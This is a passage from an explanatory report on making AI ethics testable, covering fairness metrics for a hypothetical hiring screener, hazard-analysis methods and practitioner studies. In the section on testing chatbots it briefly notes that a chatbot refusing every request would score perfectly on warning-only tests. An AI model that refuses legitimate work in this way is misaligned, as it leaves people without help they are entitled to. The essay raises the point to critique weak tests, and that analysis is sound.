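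The findings on enforcement offer more support, because enforcing a code means checking what people did and acting on the result, much as safety testing does when a failed test blocks a release. But these findings support checks with consequences, which a company could also attach to a code of principles. Much of the research also concerns misconduct that most people would recognise, such as fraud or paying kickbacks. An engineer choosing between equal opportunity and demographic parity may want to do the right thing but not know which option is right, and enforcement would not resolve that.

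Researchers could compare codes and procedures directly by giving some practitioners a code, some a procedure and some both, and then examining the systems they build. Giving practitioners both would be closest to Ethics as a Service.

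## How does an ethical principle become a test that an engineer can run?

To turn a principle such as "be fair" into a test, people have to decide what the system must do, how to measure it and what results are good enough. Software can then do much of the remaining work.

### From principle to release gate

Suppose a company has promised to be fair and wants to use a screener, a program that reads job applications and selects people for interview. The table shows one way to turn that promise into a test an engineer can run.

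| Step | What someone has to settle | Example for the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Which value is at stake | Fairness |
| Requirement | What the system must do in this setting | Give groups A and B similar chances of an interview |
| Metric | What to measure | The selection ratio: the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's |
| Threshold | Which results are acceptable | 0.8 or more |
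| Test data | Whom to measure it on | 2,000 past applicants, half from each group |
| Release gate | What happens after a failure | The new version does not go live |
| Regression test | When to measure again | After every change to the model or its data |
| Monitoring | How to check the system in use | The same ratio every month, for real applicants |
| Named owner | Who has to respond | One tester, who receives the monthly figures |

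CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes much of this sequence in a catalogue of practices for responsible AI (RAI). In ordinary software projects, an acceptance test is a check that the customer and developers agree in advance will show that the work is done. CSIRO's *RAI Acceptance Testing* extends the idea to ethics. The team writes each ethical requirement as a user story, a short statement of what somebody needs from the system, and attaches tests to it. For the screener, a story might read, "As an applicant from group B, I want the same chance of an interview as anyone else." The customer can write the tests before the developers start work. Each principle may have its own testing leader, so a monitoring report that shows signs of bias in the live system goes to the leader for bias. The team also records who dealt with each problem and how.

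Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compiled the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* from 205 academic and 69 other sources. They want each test case to record its data, steps, expected and actual results, and the people who wrote and ran it. They also want teams to review the test cases, because test data can be biased or expose private information.

CSIRO acknowledges that acceptance tests may need frequent updates and may not cover every ethical concern. The catalogue gives examples of organisations and researchers using its practices but does not measure whether their systems improved.

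Many teams have trouble well before the release gate. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about how they turn concerns about fairness into requirements. Only three described quantifying the concern and formally documenting it. Ten usually started from a fault they had noticed in the data, such as too few examples of one group. Ten said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, which would leave a new testing leader with little guidance.

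One interviewee said that a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. An engineer could run this test because it has a metric and a threshold, but it doesn't measure fairness, since a model can be more than 80% accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group.

### A perfect screener that fails the test

The company's own test can also go wrong, even with a clear requirement and good data. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 500 in group A and 300 in group B are qualified. A perfect screener would select every qualified applicant for an interview and nobody else. It would therefore select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so the selection ratio would be 0.6 and the release gate would block it.

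The company can reach 0.8 in two simple ways. It can keep all 500 people from group A and select 400 from group B, 100 of them unqualified, or it can keep the 300 from group B and select only 375 from group A, rejecting 125 qualified people.

| Screener | Selected from A | Selected from B | Selection ratio | Qualified people selected (A / B) | Selected people who are qualified (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
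| Perfect | 500 | 300 | 0.6 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Adds 100 unqualified people from B | 500 | 400 | 0.8 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 75% |
| Rejects 125 qualified people from A | 375 | 300 | 0.8 | 75% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Neither change corrects an error, because the perfect screener made none. The screener would have passed if the company had chosen equal opportunity as its metric. That metric compares how often qualified people in each group succeed. An engineer can calculate either metric in a few lines of code. Choosing between them is the ethical decision, and the test only applies that choice.

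There is still a good argument for the selection ratio. Companies have no reliable list of who is qualified, so they have to use a substitute, such as managers' ratings of past employees. If those managers underrated people from group B, the true number of qualified applicants might be 400 instead of 300. A screener that matched the ratings perfectly would repeat the managers' bias, and an equal opportunity test would miss it because that test relies on the same ratings. The selection ratio is calculated without the ratings, so it would show the gap between the groups, but not whether the gap came from the managers' bias or from a real difference between the applicants.

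### Where the 0.8 comes from

The threshold is older than AI hiring tools. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) set out the "four-fifths rule" in its guidelines on how employers select staff. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact".

Under the guidelines, an employer can still keep a selection procedure that has an adverse impact if it can show that the procedure is valid, for example because people who score well on it go on to do the job well. The employer should also look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact. The perfect screener could therefore fall below 0.8 and still be acceptable. A release gate that automatically blocks everything below 0.8 skips the validity check and the search for alternatives that should follow a low result.

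The threshold's legal standing is also uncertain. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination, might apply to AI selection tools. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has since concluded that the 1978 guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of that law. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned in July to rescind the guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII, which lets workers challenge a practice that hits one group harder and lets employers defend it as necessary for the job. But a team that chose 0.8 only because it was the official figure would need another reason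 to keep it.

### Passing by luck

A test on a small group of people can pass or fail by chance. Suppose the company tests its screener on 100 applicants from each group, and the screener selects 30 from group A and 24 from group B. The ratio is exactly 0.8, so the screener passes. If it had selected one fewer person from group B, it would have failed. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the result, runs from about 0.51 to 1.27. The screener might be selecting people from group B about half as often as people from group A, or more often.

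More data narrows the interval, but perhaps less than an engineer would hope. With 1,000 applicants from each group and the same selection rates, the interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.93, which still includes both passing and failing values. With 10,000 from each group, it runs from about 0.76 to 0.84.

The company could build this uncertainty into its threshold, but then it would have to decide who should bear the risk of a mistake. If it required the whole interval to lie above 0.8, then with 100 applicants per group it would block a screener that selected 30 people from each, because the interval would start at about 0.65. If it blocked a screener only when the whole interval lay below 0.8, it would allow one that selected 30 people from group A and only 14 from group B, from groups of the same size. The stricter rule protects applicants better but blocks some fair screeners that the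 lenient rule would allow.

The EEOC guidelines allow some judgement in applying the four-fifths rule. A large gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, while one that satisfies the rule may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies can consider results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. The company could likewise pool several months of monitoring data before drawing a conclusion.

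### Why the metrics conflict

The perfect screener's problem is a general one. Common fairness metrics conflict when two groups have different base rates (the share of each group that is qualified).

Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of its qualified applicants whom the screener selects, and *f* the share of its unqualified applicants whom it selects. The group's overall selection rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Equalised odds requires *t* to be the same in both groups, and *f* too. If they are, the gap between the two selection rates is:

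(*p* for group A − *p* for group B) × (*t* − *f*)

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the screener is no more likely to select a qualified person than an unqualified one. So when base rates differ, any screener that is better than chance must break one of the two rules.

A third metric compares the share of selected people in each group who are qualified. Suppose an imperfect screener selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds. From group A it selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people, so 80% of those selected are qualified. From group B it selects 240 qualified and 140 unqualified people, so only 63% are. The ratio of the two groups' selection rates is 0.76, which is also below the 0.8 threshold.

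The same conflict arises with COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The investigative news organisation ProPublica found that it overestimated the risk for black defendants compared with white ones. Boufaied and colleagues explain that, under the "impossibility theorem", if COMPAS's predictions of reoffending are equally reliable for black and white defendants, its error rates for the two groups cannot be equal.

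Better prediction resolves only part of the conflict. The perfect screener satisfied equalised odds, and everyone it selected from either group was qualified. But as a screener improves, *t* − *f* grows, and so does the gap in selection rates. A better model therefore won't give the company both an accurate screener and equal selection rates. The company might do more by changing who applies, or by checking whether its definition of "qualified" makes sense.

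### Using several tests to start a discussion

*Test-Driven Ethics for Machine Learning*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, recommends that if no single metric captures fairness, a team measure several and discuss the results. The approach borrows from test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code that has to pass them. The team treats each version of a system as a hypothesis about its ethical effects and then tries to disprove that hypothesis.

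Each round has three parts:

1. The team writes several tests for each principle it is working on. For a credit-scoring system, one test of fairness might compare outcomes for men and women, another might ask whether the system improves conditions for the least fortunate, and a third might check that nobody obtained the data by deception.
2. The developers discuss the results with managers, users and other people the system affects, including marginalised groups.
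3. The team records its decisions, checks how the system works in use, and looks for new requirements or better tests.

The company might begin with one principle and add others later. Some of the research, such as watching how recruiters actually use the screener, could be done without numbers.

Under CSIRO's approach, an acceptance test is like a contract, and passing it shows that the developers have done what they promised. In test-driven ethics, a failure is useful mainly because it prompts discussion. The hiring company's screener would pass on equal opportunity and fail on the selection ratio. Someone from group B might then ask why so few of the group's applicants count as qualified, and the discussion might reveal that the company demands a degree the job doesn't need. Dropping that requirement could improve the ratio without the company selecting unqualified people or rejecting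 qualified ones.

The article in Communications of the ACM reports no trial of the method and says the tests and discussions would add significant costs. After the discussion, somebody still has to decide whether a system that passed one test and failed another goes live. If the company waits for the results to set its rule, it can declare that the test it passed was the one that mattered, a form of the toolkit misuse that Morley and colleagues feared. It could avoid this by agreeing beforehand which failures block a release and who can make an exception.

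### Testing a system that writes

The company might add a chatbot that answers applicants' questions and explains rejections. A screener can only select or reject each person, but a chatbot can write almost anything, and many different answers could be acceptable. A test oracle is what engineers use to decide whether an output is right. The calendar is the oracle for the next-day date function, but there is no similar reference for checking whether a rejection letter is kind and honest.

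*Ethics Testing* lists the missing oracle as one of four obstacles. The others are that computer scientists and social scientists understand ethics differently, that standard measures of software quality, such as ISO/IEC 25010, leave ethics out, and that engineers have no systematic way to choose what to test. A fairness test can compare two groups, but harmful content takes many forms, including threats, scams and the promotion of eating disorders.

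Engineers can test without an oracle by comparing answers. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave a chatbot the same query with Christian and Muslim test cases, and called the chatbot fair if the results were equal. The tester does not need to know the ideal answer, only that religion should make no difference to it. But a chatbot that gave equally insulting answers in both cases would also pass. Two answers will also rarely match word for word, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

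The chatbot behaved differently when the wording of a query changed, so the same practitioner rephrased the queries many times and picked the versions where attributes such as religion affected its responses less. That could improve the product if the company controls the wording of its prompts, but it would be a bad way to choose tests, because applicants will use their own words.

*Ethics Testing* proposes a more systematic method. A team starts with a principle, such as "do no harm", and uses a published list of 13 kinds of harmful content as a coverage target, so it can see which kinds it has not yet tested. Software then creates each test by inserting a harmful phrase into a harmless request. Because the software put the phrase there, the tester knows that the system should give a warning. If the system produces the content without one, it fails the test.

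The paper's five case studies used versions of this method on tools that generate code, images, video and text. Small changes to a request could make a warning disappear, and one service treated similar requests differently depending on whether the user wanted an image or a video. These were individual examples, some from systems as old as ChatGPT 3.5, so they show that the method can find failures, but not how common such failures are or how today's models would perform.

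The method also relies on an ethical decision about when a warning is appropriate. A historian may need help writing about genocide, and a system that helped without a warning would fail a test that expects one whenever the word appears. If the team tests only for warnings, a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. The team therefore also needs to test legitimate requests, and people will disagree about whether some requests are legitimate.

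Chance is a problem here too, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a tester asks the question 300 times and sees no harmful answer, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100,000 conversations a year would give about 1,000 harmful answers.

### Principles that resist testing

Lu and colleagues recommend that if nobody can tell whether a system meets an ethical requirement, the team should revise or remove the requirement. This is sensible for a list of tests, since a test that no system can fail is useless. But a company that applied the same rule to its principles would keep the ones that are easiest to measure. Lu and colleagues also complain that researchers have concentrated on principles that are easier to express mathematically, such as privacy and fairness, and note that human-centred values are hard to check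 with numbers.

Autonomy is one such value. An engineer can test whether a recruiter can overrule the screener, and can count how often recruiters do. If they overrule it in 1% of cases, they may be checking carefully and finding few mistakes, or they may have stopped checking. To find out which, someone would have to watch the recruiters at work and ask them how they decide.

Solidarity, which means roughly that people should share burdens and support those who lose out, is even harder to test. *Ethics Testing* bases its definition of ethics on 17 groups of principles, which do not include solidarity. Suppose the screener replaces twenty recruiters. No test of the screener's output could settle what the company owes them, because that does not depend on the output. The company could promise to retrain them, and an auditor could check whether it had, but this would test the company's conduct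 instead of its software. Someone would also have to judge whether retraining was enough, and the recruiters might reasonably expect a say in that.

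## Which safety engineering methods carry over to ethics, and where does the comparison break down?

Testing the screener's output could not establish what the company owed the twenty recruiters it replaced. Safety engineers have methods for examining more than a product's output, and researchers have tried several of them on unfairness and other ethical harms.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

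In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a product or process part by part and works out how each part could go wrong. The method dates from a US military document of 1949, and Ford brought it into car-making in the 1970s. For each possible failure, or failure mode, the team writes down the effect and the cause, then gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence measures how likely the failure is. Detection measures how easily the failure could slip past the team's checks, so a 10 means the checks would almost certainly miss it. The team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first.

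Two failures of the hiring company's screener might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a career break as missing experience | Rejects qualified applicants, most of them women | 7 | 6 | 9 | 378 |
| Crashes on an unusual file format | Applicants have to send their CVs again | 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 |

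The career-break failure has by far the highest score, partly because nobody learns that the rejected applicants were qualified. If a recruiter reread fifty rejected applications every month, the detection score might fall to 4 and the total to 168.

The arithmetic is crude because it can rank a rare disaster level with a frequent nuisance. A failure with severity 9 and occurrence 2 gets the same total as one with severity 2 and occurrence 9, if both are equally hard to detect. The severity score also depends on whose harm the team counts. The company might rate the loss of a few good candidates at only 3, which would cut the total from 378 to 162.

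Lu and colleagues recommend failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) because a team can use it to find ethical risks at the start of development, when they are cheaper to fix. But they warn that a method like FMEA, which works upwards from the parts, cannot detect complex failures of the whole system.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method designed to find failures of that kind. Analysts begin with losses, or outcomes that the people involved would find unacceptable. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking AI systems against ethical requirements, includes loss of fairness among its examples. The analysts then identify hazards that could lead to those losses and map who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Finally, they work out how each instruction on the map could cause a hazard if it were given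 wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. Analysts call these cases unsafe control actions.

| Step | Example for the screener |
|---|---|
| Loss | Qualified applicants lose a fair chance of a job |
| Hazard | The screener rejects people for lacking something the job doesn't need |
| Control action | The hiring manager tells the software team which requirements to apply |
| Unsafe control action | The manager drops the degree requirement but tells the software team a week after the screener has made its selection |
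| How it could happen | The manager never sees the rejected applications, so there seems to be no hurry |

Nothing breaks in this example. The screener applies the requirements it has, and the software team installs new ones when they arrive. An engineer who examined only the screener would find no fault, but the map shows that the manager gets no information about rejected applicants. The company could fix this by holding each selection until the manager has confirmed the requirements and looked at a sample of rejections.

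Unlike FMEA, STPA does not require an estimate of how likely a failure is. But it has been tried less in this field. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA for AI, found only a handful of earlier applications to AI systems and the harms they cause.

### What practitioners thought of the two methods

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer explained failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) using a car tyre, and system theoretic process analysis (STPA) using a new surgical technique. Each method was introduced for about five minutes and then discussed for about ten.

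The participants strongly agreed that the methods would give their work a useful structure, but they had no shared definition of a social or ethical risk. Some meant harm to users, some a breach of the company's AI principles, and others a violation of human rights. A product manager said that sociologists tended to think about harms and engineers about failures. Several participants liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose.

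Some of them also said FMEA left out the social setting unless the team already understood it, and wanted guidance on whether to count effects on the company, its users or society. Likelihood was also hard to score, because a researcher might not know whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely. Rismani and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

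The interviews give some reason to doubt that ethics will seem more relatable if it resembles safety testing. One product manager said FMEA and STPA were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person. Software engineers know regression tests and code review, but many have never done a hazard analysis. Many participants did know processes like FMEA but found parts of STPA foreign, even though they thought FMEA was weaker on social context. However, only two of the 30 participants were engineers, and all 30 were giving first impressions.

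Finding time for safety analysis may be difficult even where safety is a long-standing concern. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month study of hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA and completed eight. They dropped seven others because participants did not have time.

### Trying the methods on image generators and hiring

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then carried out both kinds of analysis themselves for *Beyond the ML Model*, studying how artists use text-to-image systems, which produce a picture from a written description. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such systems. They applied each method, unaltered, to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and using the finished product. Each analysis took the lead author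 10 to 12 hours.

Researchers used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find more than 50 possible failures and hazards without needing to know how the image model worked inside. With both methods, they identified the risk that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words or words that only some social groups use. Artists from those groups might then be unable to generate the images they wanted. With STPA, they also identified problems between teams, such as the responsible AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

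The study shows that the methods can identify plausible ethical hazards, including some that the researchers had not seen discussed before. It doesn't show that the hazards were real, and without a comparison group it can't show that the methods work better than an afternoon of unstructured discussion. The researchers checked their findings against published work, but acknowledged that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened.

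In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted an older form of hazard analysis to study hiring at a machinery company and a public university. They mapped each hiring process with the staff who ran it and listed the points where it could treat people unfairly. They found 15 hazards at the company and 14 at the university, and only four of the 29 concerned AI. One of the four was that the university might use a language model to write interview questions, which would help candidates who had practised with the same model. Most of the non-AI hazards concerned people, such as tired reviewers or managers who wrote a job description with a favourite in mind.

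Two analysts searched for hazards separately before comparing notes. Both found seven of the 15 hazards at the company and six of the 14 at the university. Only one analyst found each of the others, so a company that relied on one person could miss many of them.

Staff accepted most of the hazards but disputed some. The analysts worried that job descriptions might exclude people for subjective reasons, but a company participant replied that if a job needs an extrovert, an introvert is not qualified for it. University staff rejected the claim that nobody oversaw the process, because someone already did. They also pointed to informal arrangements in the "messy world around these processes" that the map had left out.

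When Broccia and colleagues tried the method earlier with twelve academics, one participant compared it to familiar ways of thinking about safety. Morley and colleagues predicted this sort of recognition, though here it came from an academic rather than an industry practitioner.

### An audit before launch

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, but somebody still has to decide whether the product should go ahead. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit to inform that decision, in which a company's own auditors follow a system through development and check it against the company's AI principles. The auditors first examine the intended use and its likely social impact. They then map the people involved, collect documents about the data and the model, test the system, and weigh the remaining risks before recommending what to do.

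Much of the framework comes from older industries. Aerospace supplied design checklists and the practice of tracing a finished system back to the decisions behind it. Medical device makers keep a design history file, which records how they developed a product, and the framework's auditors would keep one too. Finance has long used internal auditors who examine their colleagues' work and concentrate on the biggest risks. The framework also uses failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA).

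Raji and colleagues did not think ordinary quality assurance was enough, because a system can pass it and still fail ethical expectations. The screener might run without crashing, meet its accuracy target and do exactly what the customer ordered, while rejecting people because they had taken career breaks. Quality assurance would catch this only if somebody had written a requirement about it, so the auditors have to examine the requirements as well as the product. They would still work for the company, and this conflict of interest led Morley and colleagues to give auditing to an outside board.

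### Arguing that a system is acceptable

Safety engineers in aviation, defence and healthcare often have to persuade a regulator before anyone can use their system. They do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

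In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) offer a template for making the same kind of argument about ethics. They call it PRAISE and illustrate it with an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre. The main claim is that using the taxis would be ethically acceptable, by which they mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use them.

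To support the claim, the people writing the case:

1. List who benefits and how, with evidence. Passengers might travel more cheaply, and residents might breathe cleaner air.
2. List who bears risks, including invasion of privacy and loss of income as well as injury.
3. List whose autonomy the taxis could limit, for example by giving a passenger no way to stop a car that is malfunctioning.
4. Put the three lists side by side and judge whether the overall distribution is fair.

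Transparency supports every step, because outsiders need enough information to check the argument.

The fourth step examines how risks and benefits are distributed, which a test of the taxis could not do. If pedestrians bear a risk and get nothing in return, the service has to change or compensate them. The same applies to human taxi drivers who may lose their jobs, and it would apply to the twenty recruiters whom the screener replaced. Affected people or their representatives discuss the distribution with specialists from several fields, and someone independent, such as an ethicist, tries to stop the most powerful participants from dominating.

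Porter and colleagues don't claim that engineers can use PRAISE as a checklist. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure harms such as anxiety, loss of privacy or discrimination, or how much of each is tolerable. Their robo-taxi example shows how the argument fits together but contains no real evidence. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) used the template for a real type of product, AI voice agents in healthcare.

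### How ethical harms differ from accidents

The first objection to the comparison is that people can disagree about what counts as an ethical failure. Almost everyone would call an exploding gas tank a failure, but people can disagree about whether a job really needs an extrovert. In the text-to-image trial, Rismani and colleagues listed an artist choosing a potentially harmful picture as a failure, then noted that it might not be one, because some art is meant to provoke. Choosing between fairness metrics raises the same difficulty.

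Ethical harms are also harder to count than accidents. Investigators know when a plane has crashed, but an applicant rejected by an AI hiring screener may never suspect anything was wrong. The harm may also be small for each person but large across thousands. Its causes can be just as hard to trace. If someone applies to thirty companies with similar screeners and hears nothing, no single rejection explains why they are still unemployed.

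Some objections concern a product's purpose. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Engineers could use FMEA or STPA to make it slightly safer, but this would not resolve the objection that nobody should automate this judgement at all. They write that neither method is adequate for answering the question "is this a good technology for society?"

### How much of the difference survives

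Defenders of the comparison can reply that safety depends on value judgements too. Porter and colleagues regard safety as a part of ethics, because avoiding harm is an ethical concern. They add that it can be right to expose people to some risk, as drivers do whenever they go to the shops. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and measurement alone cannot settle that. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of risk that refers to consequences for "something that humans value". On that definition, an unfair rejection can be a risk in the same sense as an injury.

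Safety experts' judgments are also less precise than the comparison may suggest. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures on ten-point scales. For half of the failures, their scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, hospital teams analysed the use of two antibiotics and left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. The teams' scores did not correlate significantly with the hospital's incident records.

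The causes of safety failures are almost as hard to trace as the causes of ethical ones. Many accidents have no single broken part, so safety engineers developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and have had to learn to study whole organisations.

Some of the difference in counting comes from poor record-keeping. Without the hospital's incident database, researchers could not have discovered that the antibiotic teams had missed something important. The hiring company could start a similar database by following up a sample of rejected applicants. Fairness evaluators could also report their results more carefully. Wilson and colleagues found that only one of 21 common measures of fairness in hiring tools could express how probable an unfair outcome was, and that 75% of results came without any estimate of how much they might vary. Better records won't help as much with harms such as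 humiliation or loss of autonomy, which have no agreed unit of measurement.

The objection that people disagree about what counts as a failure is harder to answer. The radiotherapy staff gave very different scores, but they resolved the differences in a meeting, and presumably they all wanted the patient to get the right dose. Job applicants have competing interests. If the company has only fifty interviews to offer and lowers the threshold for one group, someone from another group loses a place, and the two may never agree on which result was the failure. Safety has such conflicts too, as when a factory's owner saves money and its neighbours bear the risk, but the owner and the neighbours would both recognise an explosion as an accident.

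The hardest difference to remove is over purpose. Engineers can make a missile very safe for the soldiers who store it, but that doesn't justify firing it. Hazard analysts normally take a product's purpose as given and look for ways it could go wrong. An ethics assurance case can go further, because whoever writes it has to show that the product benefits people and that those affected could not reasonably reject it. Porter and colleagues accept that the answer may be not to deploy the system. But if the company writes the case after spending years on the product, it has a strong reason to describe the benefits generously.

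## Do engineers take up ethics procedures, and what becomes of them?

A hazard analysis or an ethics assurance case does no good if no engineer produces one or the company ignores it. Researchers have studied whether engineers use these procedures, and what happens when they do, mainly by asking practitioners and only occasionally by watching them work. The findings are relevant to two of the claims made for the comparison with safety testing, that it makes ethics familiar to engineers and that it gets the ethics work done.

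### What 54 practitioners wanted

When Morley and colleagues proposed Ethics as a Service, they assumed that practitioners knew about ethical problems and wanted to deal with them. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) set out to check this assumption in *Operationalising AI ethics*. They collected 54 responses to a survey they circulated on social media and mailing lists, and interviewed six people based in the UK.

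In the survey, 91% of respondents thought it very important to design AI products ethically, but many seem to have had a narrow idea of what that involves. When asked which principles their company claimed to follow, 41% chose privacy and security and only 7% chose autonomy or solidarity. The most common answers about the benefits of ethical design were social impact (46%) and consumer trust (43%). Fewer people expected a better product, which is slightly awkward for the comparison with quality assurance.

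More respondents wanted each kind of help on the survey's list than had it, and the gap was widest for practical resources. Seven of the 54 had used ethical design specifications, while 15 thought they would be useful. For codes of conduct, the figures were about 11 and 13. This fits the idea that practitioners have enough principles and too few procedures, but the gap for design specifications is only eight people, and 39 of the 54 did not say these would be useful.

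In the interviews, people complained that there were too many frameworks to choose from and that the principles meant different things to different people. One interviewee found AI ethics "tick-boxy". Another wanted to do the right thing but said, "we just don't know what that is or how to do it." Several would have preferred enforceable standards, provided these were relatable and specified what to do. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) reports similar views from nine practitioners, several of whom thought standardised outside oversight would bring a consistency the field lacks.

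These people asked for more prescriptive guidance than Morley and colleagues wanted to give. The survey paper describes ethics frameworks as guardrails, which keep practitioners within agreed limits but don't tell them what to do in each case.

Morley and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to put prompts into the project management software that teams already use, so that a particular question comes up at a particular stage. The suggestion came from an interviewee's remark that ethics became too much of a burden when people thought of it as "something else to do". The aim is to make ethics review as standard a part of the work as code review. That would make it hard to forget, but Kästner noted that developers skim code reviews when a deadline is close, and they could skim ethics reviews too.

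The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and people who answer a survey about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Morley and colleagues also suspect that some participants misunderstood the questions and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The published results don't cover whether practitioners saw ethics as similar to safety testing, so the survey supports the prediction about familiarity only indirectly.

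### From improvised to routine

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people in industry. Many developers in the earlier studies did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, but most in the later studies did. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they had noticed a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

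Practice changed too, with 2023 as the rough dividing line:

| Activity | Earlier studies | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Often absent, or left to a keen individual or a reaction to bad publicity | Many teams have in-house procedures, and some start before they build the model |
| Documentation | Missing or piecemeal, with no reward for doing it | More standardised, and part of some people's performance targets |
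| Software toolkits | Few practitioners had used one, and some had never heard of them | Teams use them in audits and adapt them to their own products |
| Company policy | Principles with little connection to technical work | Some companies have compulsory checklists and internal audits |

In one early study, developers described coming across bias "by happenstance". In a later one, fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their employer helped them learn the tools. This is the best evidence that practitioners can come to treat ethics as part of normal engineering work.

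The change may look larger than it was, because researchers now interview different people. Companies now employ fairness specialists, and one of the studies that found dedicated testing pipelines was of such specialists. An ordinary developer at the same company might describe a less orderly process. The studies also focus heavily on the United States and Europe, with only nine including participants from Asia, and few cover generative AI. Most rely on what people said about their work, and only two of the 161 were controlled experiments.

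Alongside the progress, Deng and colleagues found two complaints throughout the period. In more than 100 papers, researchers reported that the available policies, processes and tools were too abstract for real projects. In more than 120, they reported that companies gave the work less priority than the rest of AI development. These figures measure how often researchers hear each complaint, not how many companies have the problem or whether it is getting better. But both complaints still appear in papers from 2024 and 2025, after the work had supposedly become routine.

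A company can make fairness testing routine and still give it low priority, for example by running a test before every release but giving its team only two days to look into the results. Participants in two recent studies said that deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. Start-ups find this work even harder because many are struggling to survive and have no team for it.

The complaint about abstraction applies to processes and tools as well as to principles. This is a bigger problem for the procedural approach, which was meant to make principles concrete, because writing a principle out as a series of steps evidently does not make it concrete enough. A general fairness toolkit may not suit a hospital that has to decide whom to treat first, or a company that wants to know whether its chatbot is manipulating people. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something tailored to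 a particular product, industry or stage of development. Some researchers have responded by designing procedures with the people who will use them. One group worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, a tool that helps developers think about possible harms while they prototype with a language model.

### Checklists and toolkits at work

Fairness checklists resemble familiar engineering routines about as closely as any ethics procedure does. Madaio and colleagues studied them in 2020 and found that practitioners rarely used them in their daily work, and that some feared they would become a box-ticking exercise. The study also found that checklists could turn improvised work into a regular process and support the lone employee who kept raising the subject of fairness.

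In another study of checklists, published in 2024, Madaio and colleagues found that data scientists and product managers were changing the items to suit their projects and building them into the tools they already used. Deng and colleagues count this as progress, but it also shows how much users must still work out themselves. An item such as "check for unfair outcomes" doesn't help with the hiring company's screener until somebody decides which outcomes and groups to look at. In separate research from the same year, Madaio and colleagues found that practitioners often learned how to do responsible AI work from mentors and peers on the job. A checklist may therefore work much better in a team that has an experienced person to ask.

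People can misuse toolkits even when they adopt them willingly. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. Morley and colleagues had worried that companies would do this deliberately if tools were too flexible. The practitioners in the study may have done it out of ignorance, but that would not help anyone harmed by the model's decisions.

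In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This often fails because other information can stand in for the missing column. The screener that marked applicants down for career breaks would still reject more women than men. Deleting the column would also make the problem harder to measure, since the company could no longer compare the two groups.

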